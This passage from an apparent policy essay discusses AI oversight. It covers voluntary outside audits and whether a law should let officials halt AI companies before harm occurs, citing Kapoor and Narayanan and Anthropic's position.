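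These measures help people notice and diagnose failures, and none requires a disaster first. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, they found no concrete federal action on the three measures they named. The outside audits that the White House has since arranged are voluntary.

The two sides still disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a company before it has harmed anyone. In its objection to the June order, Anthropic said the government should have that power, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a law would address Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about bypassing normal government, but not their complaint about restricting people before harm occurs. It could specify which test results would justify a halt, how long it could last without review, and what a company would have to show to end it. It would also have to cover models that companies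 use only internally.
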